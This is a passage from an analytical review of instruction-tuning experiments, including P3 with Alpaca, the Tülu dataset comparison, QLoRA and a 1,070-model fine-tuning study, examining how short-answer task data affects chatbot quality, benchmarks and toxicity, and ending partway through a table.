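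Adding P3 to Alpaca barely changed the average NLP score, which moved by 0.03 points at 7B and 0.01 at 13B, while the chat score fell by 2.4 and 3.0 points. Alpaca alone had already provided much of the possible NLP gain. At 13B, it raised the base model's average by 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for P3, which was made for such tasks. When the mixture contained code, adding P3 raised the NLP average by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

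Adding P3 to Alpaca left the average score flat because gains on some benchmarks offset losses on others. At 7B, adding P3 raised WinoGrande by 2.4 points and MMLU by 1.7, and lowered RACE by 1.6 and HellaSwag by 2.6. At 13B, MMLU rose by 3.3, while RACE fell by 1.9 and HellaSwag by 2.9. The group's explanation is that a model does best on benchmarks that resemble its training data, and they saw RACE and HellaSwag as closer to the story completion in Alpaca than to P3.

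The MMLU result at 13B is probably the best argument for including P3. Every kind of fine-tuning lowered the base model's score of 52.1, and Alpaca lowered it the most, to 47.9. Adding P3 brought it back up to 51.2. This is the trade-off mentioned earlier with the alignment tax. Gaining three points of MMLU may be worth losing three points of chat quality for someone who needs a model to answer exam questions, but it seems a poor trade for most chatbots.

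At 7B, the model trained on P3 alone had the best NLP average of all eight models and the worst chat score of the seven that the judge scored. The group therefore urged other researchers to evaluate chat skills as well as benchmark accuracy. The Self-Instruct experiment had shown a similar mismatch between NLP and chat scores.

The damage was worst on HumanEval. After training on P3 alone, the 7B model's pass rate fell from 13.7% to 4.6% and the 13B model's from 15.4% to 0.3%. Given ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the 13B model solved three, while the untuned base model solved 43. A likely reason is that a model trained to output a label or a phrase rarely writes out a whole function. It's unlikely that 20,000 short examples erased its knowledge of Python.

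The collapse disappeared once the training data included code. The CP models passed slightly more single attempts than the C models at both sizes, so 20,000 programming examples kept P3 from lowering that score. P3 still lowered the chat quality score, even with 20,000 Alpaca examples in the mixture.

### Whether the larger model coped better with variety

Wang and colleagues found that the 13B model scored best on HumanEval when trained on Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and P3, while the 7B model scored best without P3. They took this as a sign that larger models have more capacity and can make better use of varied instructions. If they are right, C(N) should shrink as the model grows, because a large model could learn P3's tasks without losing its conversational style.

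At 13B, adding P3 to the chat and code data improved coding substantially. The ACP model passed 20.2% of single attempts, compared with 17.1% for the AC model, and with ten attempts per problem it solved 54 problems, compared with 45. At 7B, adding P3 lowered both scores.

But this is one comparison out of four. When P3 was added to Alpaca without code, the 7B model's HumanEval score hardly changed, while the 13B model's fell from 15.1% to 8.3%. P3 alone also hurt the 13B model more. Adding P3 to CodeAlpaca made almost no difference at either size. On the NLP benchmarks, too, P3 helped the 13B model more than the 7B model only when the mixture already contained both Alpaca and CodeAlpaca. In the other comparisons, the 7B model gained more or neither model gained.

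The best mixture on the NLP average did change with size, from P3 alone at 7B to P3 with CodeAlpaca at 13B. This gives the claim a little support, since the larger model did best with a more varied mixture. But the margins are thin, and at 7B the CP model came second by only 0.2 points.

The chat scores suggest the opposite. The best mixture at both sizes was Alpaca with CodeAlpaca, without P3. Adding P3 also lowered the chat score more at 13B than at 7B in all three comparisons. Going from 7B to 13B raised the score by an average of 4.3 points without P3 and 2.9 points with it.

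Adding P3 lowered scores more at 13B than at 7B, especially for logical correctness, insightfulness and factuality, although readability and conciseness fell slightly less. In a separate comparison of four sizes of one chatbot, Ye and colleagues found that logical correctness improved rapidly with size and readability only slowly. P3 may therefore have limited the larger model's gains partly in skills that benefit more from size. This is a guess from two model sizes, and the difference between their losses could be ordinary variation between training runs.

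The group listed as a limitation that they had tried only two sizes, and suggested that larger models may be able to handle more kinds of instruction without losing performance on any evaluation. That is reasonable to expect, but their chat scores are evidence against it, at least up to 13B.

### The amount of P3

All the chat scores come from equal shares of each dataset. In a further test on the 7B model, Wang and colleagues kept Alpaca at 20,000 examples and varied the amount of P3 and CodeAlpaca. As the ratio of specialised data to Alpaca rose, both the NLP average and the HumanEval score first fell, then rose to a peak at 1.5, and fell slightly at 2.0. They attributed the final drop to overfitting, but with one run reported at each ratio, the whole pattern could also be largely noise.

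They also varied the total amount of data while keeping the shares equal, and found that both kinds of benchmark score stabilized once each dataset contributed more than about 10,000 examples. Neither test measured chat quality, so a ratio of 1.5 may be best for benchmarks but worse for a chatbot than a much smaller proportion of P3.

Task collections are much larger than chat datasets, so it matters in practice how the loss in chat performance changes with the proportion of task data. Combining all of Alpaca with the 660,000 P3 examples that the group first sampled would give nearly 13 task examples for every chat example, whereas the loss of 2.4 to 3.0 points was measured at a ratio of one to one.

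## Twelve instruction datasets compared on LLaMA models: the Tülu study

Developers who pool public datasets usually end up with a much higher share of task data than the P3 experiment's one-to-one ratio. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) tested such pools in *How Far Can Camels Go*, using Meta's first LLaMA models at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Yizhong Wang, who also worked on the Self-Instruct experiment, led the study with Hamish Ivison. Before mixing datasets, they trained a separate model on each of the twelve. They named their final models Tülu, after a hybrid camel.

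### The datasets and the tests

Three of the datasets came from academic tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions supplied about 97,000 examples, and FLAN V2, the newer collection behind Flan-PaLM, supplied a sample of 100,000. The third set was another 100,000 examples from the chain-of-thought (CoT) part of FLAN V2, where the answers include written-out reasoning.

The other nine, which included Alpaca and Code-Alpaca, were closer to what people ask of an assistant. People wrote two of them from scratch, including Open Assistant, a crowdsourced set of conversations in many languages. Language models wrote the answers in the rest. The largest source of long answers was ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly.

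Wang and colleagues put all the data into the same chat format and trained each model for two passes over its dataset. The datasets ranged from 15,000 to 210,000 examples, so the models differ in the amount of training as well as in the data.

Each ability had its own test:

- **Knowledge:** MMLU's exam questions.
- **Reasoning:** GSM, a set of grade-school math problems, and Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks.
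- **Other languages:** TydiQA, which asks questions about a supplied passage in eleven languages.
- **Coding:** HumanEval, with ten attempts at each problem.
- **Open-ended replies:** AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge. The baseline was Davinci-003, the OpenAI model that had written Alpaca's answers.
- **Safety:** ToxiGen for toxic output and TruthfulQA for common falsehoods.

### Task data alone

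The benchmark scores below are for the 13B models.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM | TydiQA | HumanEval | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | 42.3 | 14.5 | 43.2 | 28.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| CoT | 44.2 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
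| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 62.4% | 70.5% |

GPT-4 preferred the 13B FLAN model's reply to Davinci-003's on about 26 of the 805 instructions, and the ShareGPT model's reply on nearly 570. A second set of win rates in the paper, labeled AlpacaFarm, has a similarly wide gap, with 5.5% for FLAN and 68.9% for ShareGPT. Some models' scores differ by almost 7 points between the two sets, so small differences in win rate mean little here.

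On MMLU, the FLAN model beat the ShareGPT model by only 1.3 points. The lead grew to 3.5 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but that is still small compared with the loss of almost the whole win rate. The ShareGPT model also did better than the FLAN model on math and twice as well on coding. Training on either FLAN or Super-NaturalInstructions made LLaMA much worse at coding, which is consistent with P3's effect on LLaMA-2.

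Task data had a clearer advantage on math and TydiQA. The CoT model led ShareGPT by 13 points on math, which is unsurprising because it had trained on worked reasoning. On TydiQA, all three task-tuned models beat ShareGPT by about 17 to 20 points. Some of that lead may come from answer format. TydiQA scores the overlap between the model's words and a short reference answer, so a chat model that gives the right answer in a full sentence loses marks.

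### Other data with short answers

Task collections weren't the only data that led to poor win rates. The next table lists all twelve datasets in order of average answer length in tokens, with the win rates of the 13B models.

| Dataset | Average answer length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural Instructions (model-written) | 23.6 | 8.4% |
| Self-Instruct (model-written) | 29.3 | 5.0% |
| FLAN V2 (tasks) | 31.2 | 3.2% |
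| Super-NaturalInstructions (tasks) | 38.7 | 4.2% |
| Baize (ChatGPT talking to itself) | 52.8 | 21.9% |
| CoT (tasks) | 53.2 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca (model-written) | 64.6 | 21.9% |
| Code-Alpaca (model-written) | 67.8 | 15.8% |
| Dolly (human-written) | 91.3 | 13.7% |
| GPT4-Alpaca (model-written) | 161.8 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant (human-written) | 212.5 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT (shared conversations) | 357.8 | 70.5% |

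The rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.8. GPT4-Alpaca and Alpaca contain the same requests, but GPT-4 wrote the answers for the first and Davinci-003 wrote them for the second. Training on GPT-4's longer answers almost tripled the win rate. Length can't explain the whole difference, because GPT-4's answers were probably also better, and a model trained to imitate Davinci-003 would struggle to beat it.

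Answer length does not fully explain the results. The answers in CoT and Baize have almost the same average length, yet the Baize model's win rate was more than three times as high. Academic tasks seem to hurt for some reason other than short answers, perhaps the requests or the style of the answers.

The Self-Instruct result is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. Human graders had rated GPT-3 far higher when it was trained on Self-Instruct data than on Super-NaturalInstructions, but on LLaMA the two datasets' win rates are within about a percentage point of each other at both model sizes. The two comparisons used different base models and different measures. The earlier graders judged whether a reply was acceptable, while GPT-4 judged whether it was better than Davinci-003's, and a short, valid reply can be acceptable without being better. Win rates of 3% to 5% are also too close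 to zero to rank the models reliably.

GPT-4's preference for longer answers probably widened the gap too. Across the 13B models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of distinct tokens in a reply. When they replaced GPT-4 with a rule that always chose the reply with more distinct tokens, the win rates were generally higher but closely followed GPT-4's (R² = 0.91). Better models may also give more information, but the gap between 3% and 70% is not a pure measure of usefulness.

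### Adding task data to human-written chat

Wang and colleagues also trained on two mixtures, each made by simply joining datasets together. The human-written mixture combined FLAN V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. The larger mixture, used for Tülu, added GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. Based on the published dataset sizes, task data made up about 80% of the examples in the first mixture and 41% in the second.

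The shares look very different when measured in tokens, and the loss is computed over tokens. Multiplying the number of examples by the average answer length gives task data 40% to 50% of the answer tokens in the human-written mixture and under 10% in Tülu's. Most of the rest of Tülu's answer tokens come from ShareGPT's long replies.

The paper doesn't compare either mixture with a version that leaves out the task data, so it gives no direct measure of the alignment cost. The closest comparison is between Open Assistant alone and the human-written mixture, which consists of Open Assistant plus FLAN V2, CoT and Dolly. Here are the win rates at both sizes and the 13B benchmark scores:

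| Training data | Win rate, 7B | Win rate, 13B | MMLU | GSM | TydiQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 51.4% | 58.1% | 43.3 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |
| Human-written mixture | 28.7% | 35.0% | 50.2 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 25.0 |

The additions lowered the win rate by about 23 points at each size (17 or 18 in the AlpacaFarm figures). Most of the drop probably comes from FLAN and CoT. Dolly, which isn't task data and did poorly on its own, may also have contributed, but it made up only 7% of the added examples. With the additions, the 13B model got much better at math and gained 7 points on MMLU, but it got worse at coding.

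This loss looks much bigger than the 2 to 4 points lost from adding P3, although the two experiments used different scales and data. The ratio also differed, with nearly six task examples for every Open Assistant example. The ratio probably matters, but comparing these two experiments can't show how much.

### The mixtures at four sizes

Wang and colleagues trained models of every size on ShareGPT and on both mixtures. Their overall average includes the win rate, so the benchmark averages below cover only MMLU, GSM, Big-Bench Hard, TydiQA and HumanEval.

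| Size | Win rate: ShareGPT | Win rate: human-written mixture | Win rate: Tülu | Benchmarks: ShareGPT | Benchmarks: human-written mixture | Benchmarks: Tülu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 62.4% | 28.7% | 48.6% | 20.6 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| 13B | 70.5% | 35.0% | 56.5% | 28.1 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| 30B | 69.1% | 38.3% | 62.3% | 39.7 | 40.8 | 41.4 |
| 65B | 73.6% | 43.4% | 61.8% | 43.0 | 44.1 | 44.0 |

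Tülu beat the human-written mixture by 18 to 24 points of win rate. We can't infer from this what removing the task data would do, because Tülu's mixture still contains all of it. Tülu's mixture also has nearly twice as many examples and adds ShareGPT, the best dataset for open-ended replies. Either change could have helped, as could the smaller share of task data.

Tülu also trailed ShareGPT alone at every size, by 14, 14, 7 and 12 points from smallest to largest. This time the mixture had all of ShareGPT plus six other datasets. FLAN and CoT are obvious suspects, but Dolly and Code-Alpaca were also weak on this test. To separate them, someone would have to train Tülu again without FLAN and CoT. (The team's next recipe kept FLAN but used only 50,000 examples of it.)

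The benefit of the extra data depended heavily on model size. Tülu's lead over ShareGPT in average benchmark score shrank from 9.4 points at 7B to 1.0 at 65B, while its deficit in win rate showed no steady trend and was still about 12 points at 65B. Part of the lead at 7B comes from one setting of Big-Bench Hard, in which the models were told to answer without reasoning. The ShareGPT model scored 9.7 there and Tülu 38.5. Even without that setting, the lead would have shrunk considerably as the models got larger.

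*QLoRA* (2023) provides a cleaner test because it compares single datasets on models of up to 65B parameters. The researchers froze LLaMA in a compressed 4-bit form and trained small added layers on either FLAN V2 or a selection of Open Assistant's highest-rated replies. GPT-4 scored the models' replies to 80 chat prompts, and the researchers expressed each model's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's.

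| Size | MMLU: FLAN V2 | MMLU: Open Assistant | Chat score: FLAN V2 | Chat score: Open Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.5 | 36.6 | 44.8% | 87.0% |
| 13B | 51.4 | 46.4 | 47.0% | 90.4% |
| 33B | 59.2 | 57.0 | 38.0% | 97.8% |
| 65B | 63.9 | 62.2 | 48.4% | 99.3% |

FLAN's lead on MMLU fell from 7.9 points to 1.7, and its deficit in chat never dropped below 42 points. (The 33B model is the one that Wang and colleagues call 30B.) The chat scores are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of around 4 or 5 points either way, and the 65B FLAN model scored 37.0% or 59.6% depending on which reply GPT-4 read first. The gap between the two datasets is much larger than either source of error. But these results come from replacing chat data altogether, so they don't show whether mixing the two harms a large model less.

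### What human raters thought

Wang and colleagues had 18 raters, all researchers or students, read replies to 332 instructions. They first judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. Then they chose the more helpful of two replies. The raters found a large benefit from the model-written data when they compared 65B Tülu with the 65B model trained on the human-written mixture. That supports GPT-4's ranking of the two.

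GPT-4 gave the smallest Tülu, at 7B, a higher win rate than the 65B model trained on the human-written mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but human raters found the 65B model's replies acceptable more often. In a sample of 119 examples, two raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. They agreed 72% of the time on which reply was better, with partial credit for ties.

The larger model apparently gave more replies that completed the task, even if GPT-4 preferred them less often, so it would be the better model for a user who wants a correct answer. The win rates therefore probably overstate the practical harm from the task-heavy mixture, though the raters' preference at 65B suggests that it did some harm.

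### Toxic output

The toxicity test uses prompts from *ToxiGen* (2022), a dataset of over 274,000 machine-generated sentences about minority groups, half of them toxic. Wang and colleagues took only prompts designed to draw out hateful text, 500 for each of fourteen groups, and asked the models to complete them. The table gives the percentage of completions that a classifier labeled toxic.

| Training data | 7B | 13B |
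|---|---|---|
| None (untuned LLaMA) | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 85.3% | 77.3% |
| FLAN V2 | 77.5% | 61.4% |
| CoT | 63.0% | 43.9% |
| Self-Instruct | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| Open Assistant | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| ShareGPT | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Untuned LLaMA was at least as toxic as any of the task-tuned models, so the task data didn't make the model more toxic, even though the task-tuned models look dangerous next to the one trained on ShareGPT. The task data mostly failed to fix the existing toxicity, though CoT reduced it considerably. Small differences from the untuned model mean little, because the researchers prompted it differently. The untuned model continued the bare text up to the first line break, while the tuned models received the prompt inside a chat template and could write more.

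Some of the assistant-style datasets did just as badly on toxicity. Self-Instruct and Code-Alpaca left the models about as toxic as the untuned ones or worse, and Alpaca was no better than CoT. ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca contain replies from assistants that OpenAI had trained to avoid harmful output, so they probably include refusals for the new model to imitate, while NLP tasks give it little reason to refuse anything.

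The pattern was similar but milder on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions. At 13B, 25.1% of answers were both truthful and informative after training on Super-NaturalInstructions, compared with 33.4% for FLAN and 60.0% for ShareGPT. The untuned 7B and 13B models scored between 23% and 27%.

Adding task data to a mixture might do harm by weakening what a model learns from safer chat data. Toxic output rose from 39.2% with Open Assistant alone to 51.8% with the human-written mixture at 7B, and from 5.2% to 76.9% at 13B. Dolly may be partly responsible, since the models trained on it alone had rates of 72.1% and 78.9% at those sizes. The human-written mixture's rate then fell to 34.5% at 30B and 25.3% at 65B, and such erratic results make the jump at 13B hard to trust. Results for single groups sometimes varied even more. On prompts about Native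 Americans, the Dolly model's rate was 1.2% at 7B and 97.2% at 13B.

The Tülu models trained on the same FLAN, CoT and Dolly examples, and their toxic output rates were 10.6%, 0.1%, 3.0% and 7.7% from the smallest model to the largest. With enough ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca data in the mixture, the models learned to avoid most toxic completions despite the 200,000 task examples.

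## FLAN against chat data across ten base models: the 1,070-model study

The P3 and Tülu experiments both used Meta's LLaMA models, so their results could partly reflect how Meta trained those models. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve base models from many developers on the same datasets. The work came mainly from Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the University of Tokyo.

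### Ten models, ten datasets

The base models had about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four were primarily English models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, four were Chinese and four Japanese. The training data was all in English and came from ten datasets:

- **General requests:** Alpaca, UltraChat and LIMA. UltraChat contains conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, and the team kept only the first request and reply of each. LIMA is a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.
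- **Code:** CodeAlpaca and Magicoder.
- **Math:** MathInstruct and OpenMathInstruct.
- **FLAN Knowledge:** trivia and factual questions from BoolQ, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.
- **FLAN Reasoning:** ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA.
- **FLAN Comprehension:** questions about a passage, from QuAC and SQuAD.

The three FLAN subsets cover only nine datasets, all from the original 2021 collection rather than FLAN V2. Their templates leave out the list of permitted answers, so a model trained on them has to produce the short answer without it.

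The team trained each base model on 1,000 examples from each dataset for ten passes, once updating all the parameters and once using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Runs on mixtures and larger samples brought the total to 1,070 models, counting some checkpoints from the same run separately. Eleven runs failed for lack of memory.

The main results come from a much smaller grid of ten base models and ten datasets. Harada and colleagues left out Gemma 2 and one Japanese version of Mistral because their evaluation conditions were inconsistent. The remaining ten aren't fully independent, since three are Llama 3 or Mistral with extra training in Chinese or Japanese.

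### FLAN lowered most scores

Alpaca and UltraChat generally raised scores across the twelve benchmarks, while FLAN lowered most of them. The exception was Natural Questions, which is unsurprising because FLAN Knowledge includes training examples from it. LIMA helped less than Alpaca or UltraChat, despite its reputation for quality.

Ten of the twelve benchmarks test skills like exam knowledge, math and coding, and some of the damage there probably comes from answer format. An earlier report by the same team, *大規模言語モデルにおける Supervised Fine-tuningの包括的検証* (原田, 山内 and colleagues, 2025), gives detailed scores for OLMo-7B, an English model from the Allen Institute for AI. Without worked examples in the prompt, untuned OLMo scored 62.0% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. After training on FLAN Knowledge, which contains BoolQ, it scored 0.15%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the tuned model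 was almost certainly answering in a form that the scoring program didn't recognize.

Even the exception depends on whether the prompt includes a worked example. With one example, training on FLAN Knowledge raised OLMo's score on Natural Questions from 0.3% to about 9.5%, but without one, it lowered the score from 15.7% to 11.3%. So FLAN's poor benchmark results don't show that the models lost knowledge.

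### What each FLAN subset did to chat scores

The other two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, measure the quality of replies. Harada and colleagues show these effects as colors, scaled separately for each benchmark, but the Japanese report has the numbers for OLMo. GPT-4o judged the replies in the larger study. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo. The average length is in words per example.

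| Training data (1,000 examples) | Average length | MT-Bench | Change | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned OLMo) | – | 1.86 | – | 0.83% | – |
| UltraChat | 397 | 2.76 | +0.90 | 3.35% | +2.52 |
| Alpaca | 122 | 2.69 | +0.83 | 1.99% | +1.16 |
| CodeAlpaca | 44 | 2.46 | +0.60 | 1.49% | +0.66 |
| Magicoder | 300 | 2.33 | +0.47 | 1.24% | +0.41 |
| LIMA | 392 | 2.23 | +0.37 | 1.12% | +0.29 |
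| MathInstruct | 125 | 2.17 | +0.31 | 0.75% | −0.08 |
| OpenMathInstruct | 140 | 1.99 | +0.13 | 0.37% | −0.46 |
| FLAN Reasoning | 42 | 1.46 | −0.40 | 0.12% | −0.71 |
| FLAN Knowledge | 22 | 1.05 | −0.81 | 0.00% | −0.83 |
| FLAN Comprehension | 262 | 1.04 | −0.82 | 0.21% | −0.62 |

All three FLAN subsets lowered both scores, and no other dataset lowered the MT-Bench score. The drops look small only because the untuned model was already near the bottom of both scales. After training on FLAN Knowledge or FLAN Comprehension, nearly every MT-Bench reply must have received the lowest possible mark. On AlpacaEval, training on FLAN Knowledge reduced the base model's score from 0.83% to zero. FLAN Reasoning lowered the MT-Bench score the least, but the scores are too low to rank the three subsets reliably.

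Unlike GPT-3 and PaLM, OLMo gave worse replies after training on task data. The training data may explain the difference, since OLMo trained on just 1,000 examples of question answering and similar tasks, ten times over, while the full task collections are far more varied. OLMo was also far smaller, and a language model rather than a person judged its replies. With so many differences, the contrast can't be attributed to size.

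### FLAN inside a mixture

Each model in the table was trained on a single dataset. The team also trained OLMo on ten mixtures of nine datasets, leaving out a different dataset each time. All ten resulting models beat untuned OLMo on both chat tests, with MT-Bench scores between 2.19 and 2.76 and win rates between 1.18% and 2.49%.

The three mixtures that left out a FLAN subset averaged slightly lower than the other seven on MT-Bench (2.46 compared with 2.48) and slightly higher on AlpacaEval (2.2% compared with 1.9%). If FLAN did a lot of harm inside a mixture, those three should have scored higher on both. The team concluded that each dataset matters less as the variety of the training data increases.

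That is only weak reassurance for developers who pool many datasets, because each of those three mixtures still contained the other two FLAN subsets. FLAN's share fell only from a third of the examples to a little over a fifth, so the experiment can't rule out a loss like the one from adding P3 to an equal amount of Alpaca.

### Perplexity as a predictor

Harada and colleagues also looked for properties of a dataset that predict how much it will help. The best predictor was perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text. For a text of *T* tokens,

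perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. If the last probability were 0.001 instead, the perplexity would be 20. When the text is a response and the model is also given the request, perplexity is the exponential of the average fine-tuning loss per token.

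For many models and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity under the base model led to larger gains. The team suggests that such data requires the model to learn or unlearn very little. On this view, fine-tuning works best when it brings out something the model can already do.

Similarity of content predicted the gains much less well. The team measured it with BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts using a language model's representation of their meaning. The correlation between a dataset's similarity to a benchmark and the average gain was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would account for only about 1% of the variation. Math data did help with math and code data with coding, but the pattern did not hold in general.

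FLAN would fit the perplexity explanation if base models assign low probability to its answers, which seems likely for trivia questions without answer options. In a long reply, the early words make the later ones easier to predict, but a one-word answer has to be predicted from the prompt alone.

But the correlation doesn't show that perplexity is the cause. There were only ten datasets, and three of them came from FLAN. If the FLAN subsets had high perplexity but did badly for some other reason, they could produce much of the correlation by themselves. Language models wrote most of the other datasets, including Alpaca and UltraChat, and text written by one model tends to be predictable to another. So perplexity may partly be a proxy for who wrote the data. A better test would be to rewrite the same answers to be more or less predictable while keeping their content and length the same.

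Harada and colleagues offered a possible mechanism, based on OLMo's internal representations of the training examples. In the untuned model, examples from the same dataset tended to lie near each other. After training on FLAN Reasoning or FLAN Comprehension, examples from all the other datasets became harder to tell apart. They connect this with unlearning and recommend data that stays close to what the base model already finds probable. However, training on Magicoder had the same effect on the representations and improved OLMo's chat scores, so this effect alone can't be enough to make replies worse.

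### Why the weak result for length doesn't settle much

The average length of a dataset's text correlated only modestly with performance. This is weak evidence against the idea that short answers make task data harmful, because the lengths appear to include the requests. FLAN Comprehension averages 262 words per example, more than twice as many as Alpaca, but most of those words must belong to the passages, since its answers are usually just a phrase or a sentence.

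In the OLMo results, the correlation between average length and the change in MT-Bench score is about 0.36 across the ten datasets, and it rises to about 0.56 without FLAN Comprehension. Nine or ten datasets are too few for a precise estimate, but average length can't be a fair test of answer length because it counts FLAN Comprehension as long.

CodeAlpaca is better evidence against a simple length explanation. It raised both chat scores while FLAN Reasoning lowered both, even though their examples are about the same length (44 and 42 words, respectively). However, answers may make up a larger share of CodeAlpaca's examples than of FLAN Reasoning's.

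### 1,000 examples against 20,000

An average UltraChat example has about eighteen times as many words as one from FLAN Knowledge, so with equal numbers of examples, FLAN might have done badly because it gave the models too little text to learn from.

The team tested the effect of training set size by training OLMo, Qwen2.5 and the Japanese model LLM-jp-3 on 20,000 examples from each dataset. Accuracy did not consistently improve over training on 1,000 examples. According to the Japanese report, the datasets also ranked in the same order, so twenty times as many examples did not improve FLAN's position. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its poor results.

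With more passes over the training data, MMLU scores gradually fell and MT-Bench scores slowly rose, with either sample size. A developer who used MMLU to decide when to stop training would probably stop too early for a chatbot. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports a larger loss from extra data, with models trained on 1,920 examples doing up to 14% worse at answering factual questions from memory than models trained on 240.

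The comparison between full training and LoRA is harder to interpret. Full training did better on difficult math, and LoRA had a small average advantage on open-ended question answering. But the LoRA runs used a fifth of the learning rate and batches four times as large, so they made about a quarter as many updates. These differences alone could have produced gaps between the two methods.

### Consistency across families and across sizes

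The ten base models responded to the datasets in broadly similar ways. Harada and colleagues found that about five common patterns described over 90% of the variation in the changes across all ten. Models from the same family were especially alike, and a model's main language made surprisingly little difference. FLAN's poor results are therefore unlikely to be specific to LLaMA.

For each base model, the team checked whether datasets that improved one benchmark also improved another, such as the two math tests. They also checked whether pairs of datasets, such as Alpaca and UltraChat, helped on the same benchmarks. The relations between benchmarks were significantly more stable from model to model than the relations between datasets. Two datasets could complement each other in one base model and conflict in another, so a mixture that works well for Llama 3 may need adjusting for Qwen.

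Fine-tuning also helped some models with about 7 billion parameters much more than others. Averaged over all ten datasets, it raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.13 points for LLM-jp-3, 0.23 for OLMo and 3.20 for Qwen2.5. Someone comparing a small model from one developer with a large model from another could therefore easily mistake a difference between model families for an effect of size.

The study can't show whether FLAN's effect changes with model size, because all ten base models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. In terms of the alignment cost C(N), it varies the model family while holding N almost fixed. The team lists this as a limitation and leaves open whether the same patterns hold in larger models.

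## Why short-answer tasks change how a model replies

FLAN had broadly similar effects on base models from many developers, so the loss probably comes from the data and not from any one model. The short answers are the obvious possible cause, but one word is usually the right answer to a P3 prompt. If a model learned to give one-word answers only to such prompts, it would be no worse as a chatbot. Why, then, does the training also change replies to requests for advice, explanations and stories?

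Short-answer tasks may change how a model replies for four main reasons. The model may copy the length and form of its training answers, whatever the request. The training requests may be too alike to teach it to follow instructions in general. The model may still be able to answer properly but mistake a user's request for one of its training tasks. Or it may be too small to learn both short-answer tasks and chat data well. All of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

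### Copying short answers

When the answer is a single word such as "trolley", half of the terms in the fine-tuning loss train the model when to stop writing. If task data harms alignment because models copy its short answers, models trained on it should write short replies to everything, and training on longer answers to the same prompts should remove the harm.

In March 2023, the developers of GPT4All, a chatbot that Nomic AI built from LLaMA 7B, collected about a million replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo to prompts from three public sources, including P3. They used only P3's prompts, not its reference answers, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies to them were still short and alike, as Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues explain in *GPT4All*. They therefore removed the entire P3 subset, which cut the cleaned data from 806,199 pairs to 437,605. Their later paper, also called *GPT4All* (2023), adds that many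 of the replies to P3's prompts were a single word.

GPT-3.5-Turbo could write long replies, but it answered P3's prompts briefly because they ask for a choice or a label. Giving the same prompts to a good assistant therefore doesn't by itself produce longer answers. Anand and colleagues published no results for a model trained with P3 included, so their decision to exclude it is better evidence about P3's prompts than about how much harm they would have done.

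In *Orca* (2023), Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues at Microsoft kept FLAN's prompts but changed the answers. They added system messages that told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers, for instance by justifying each step, and trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the explanations. GPT-4 rated Orca's open-ended replies above those of Vicuna-13B, which was trained on ShareGPT conversations. A model can therefore learn from task prompts and still be a good chatbot. But Orca and Vicuna also differed in their prompts, teacher models and amount of data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from longer answers.

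Results from Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, allow a rough test of the effect of answer length. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on seven small datasets and had GPT-4 compare its replies with Davinci-003's. Three of the datasets have 13,533 examples each, selected automatically from FLAN V2 and Dolly as likely to help on a chosen benchmark. Lengths are apparently in words, and the win rates are not corrected for length.

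| Training data | Examples | Average request | Average answer | Win rate, loss on answers only | Win rate, loss on requests too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN and Dolly, selected for MMLU | 13,533 | 217 | 8 | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| FLAN and Dolly, selected for TydiQA | 13,533 | 147 | 25 | 5.1% | 10.1% |
| Selection from Alpaca | 5,305 | 17 | 31 | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Larger selection from Dolly | 9,229 | 17 | 57 | 21.5% | 30.8% |
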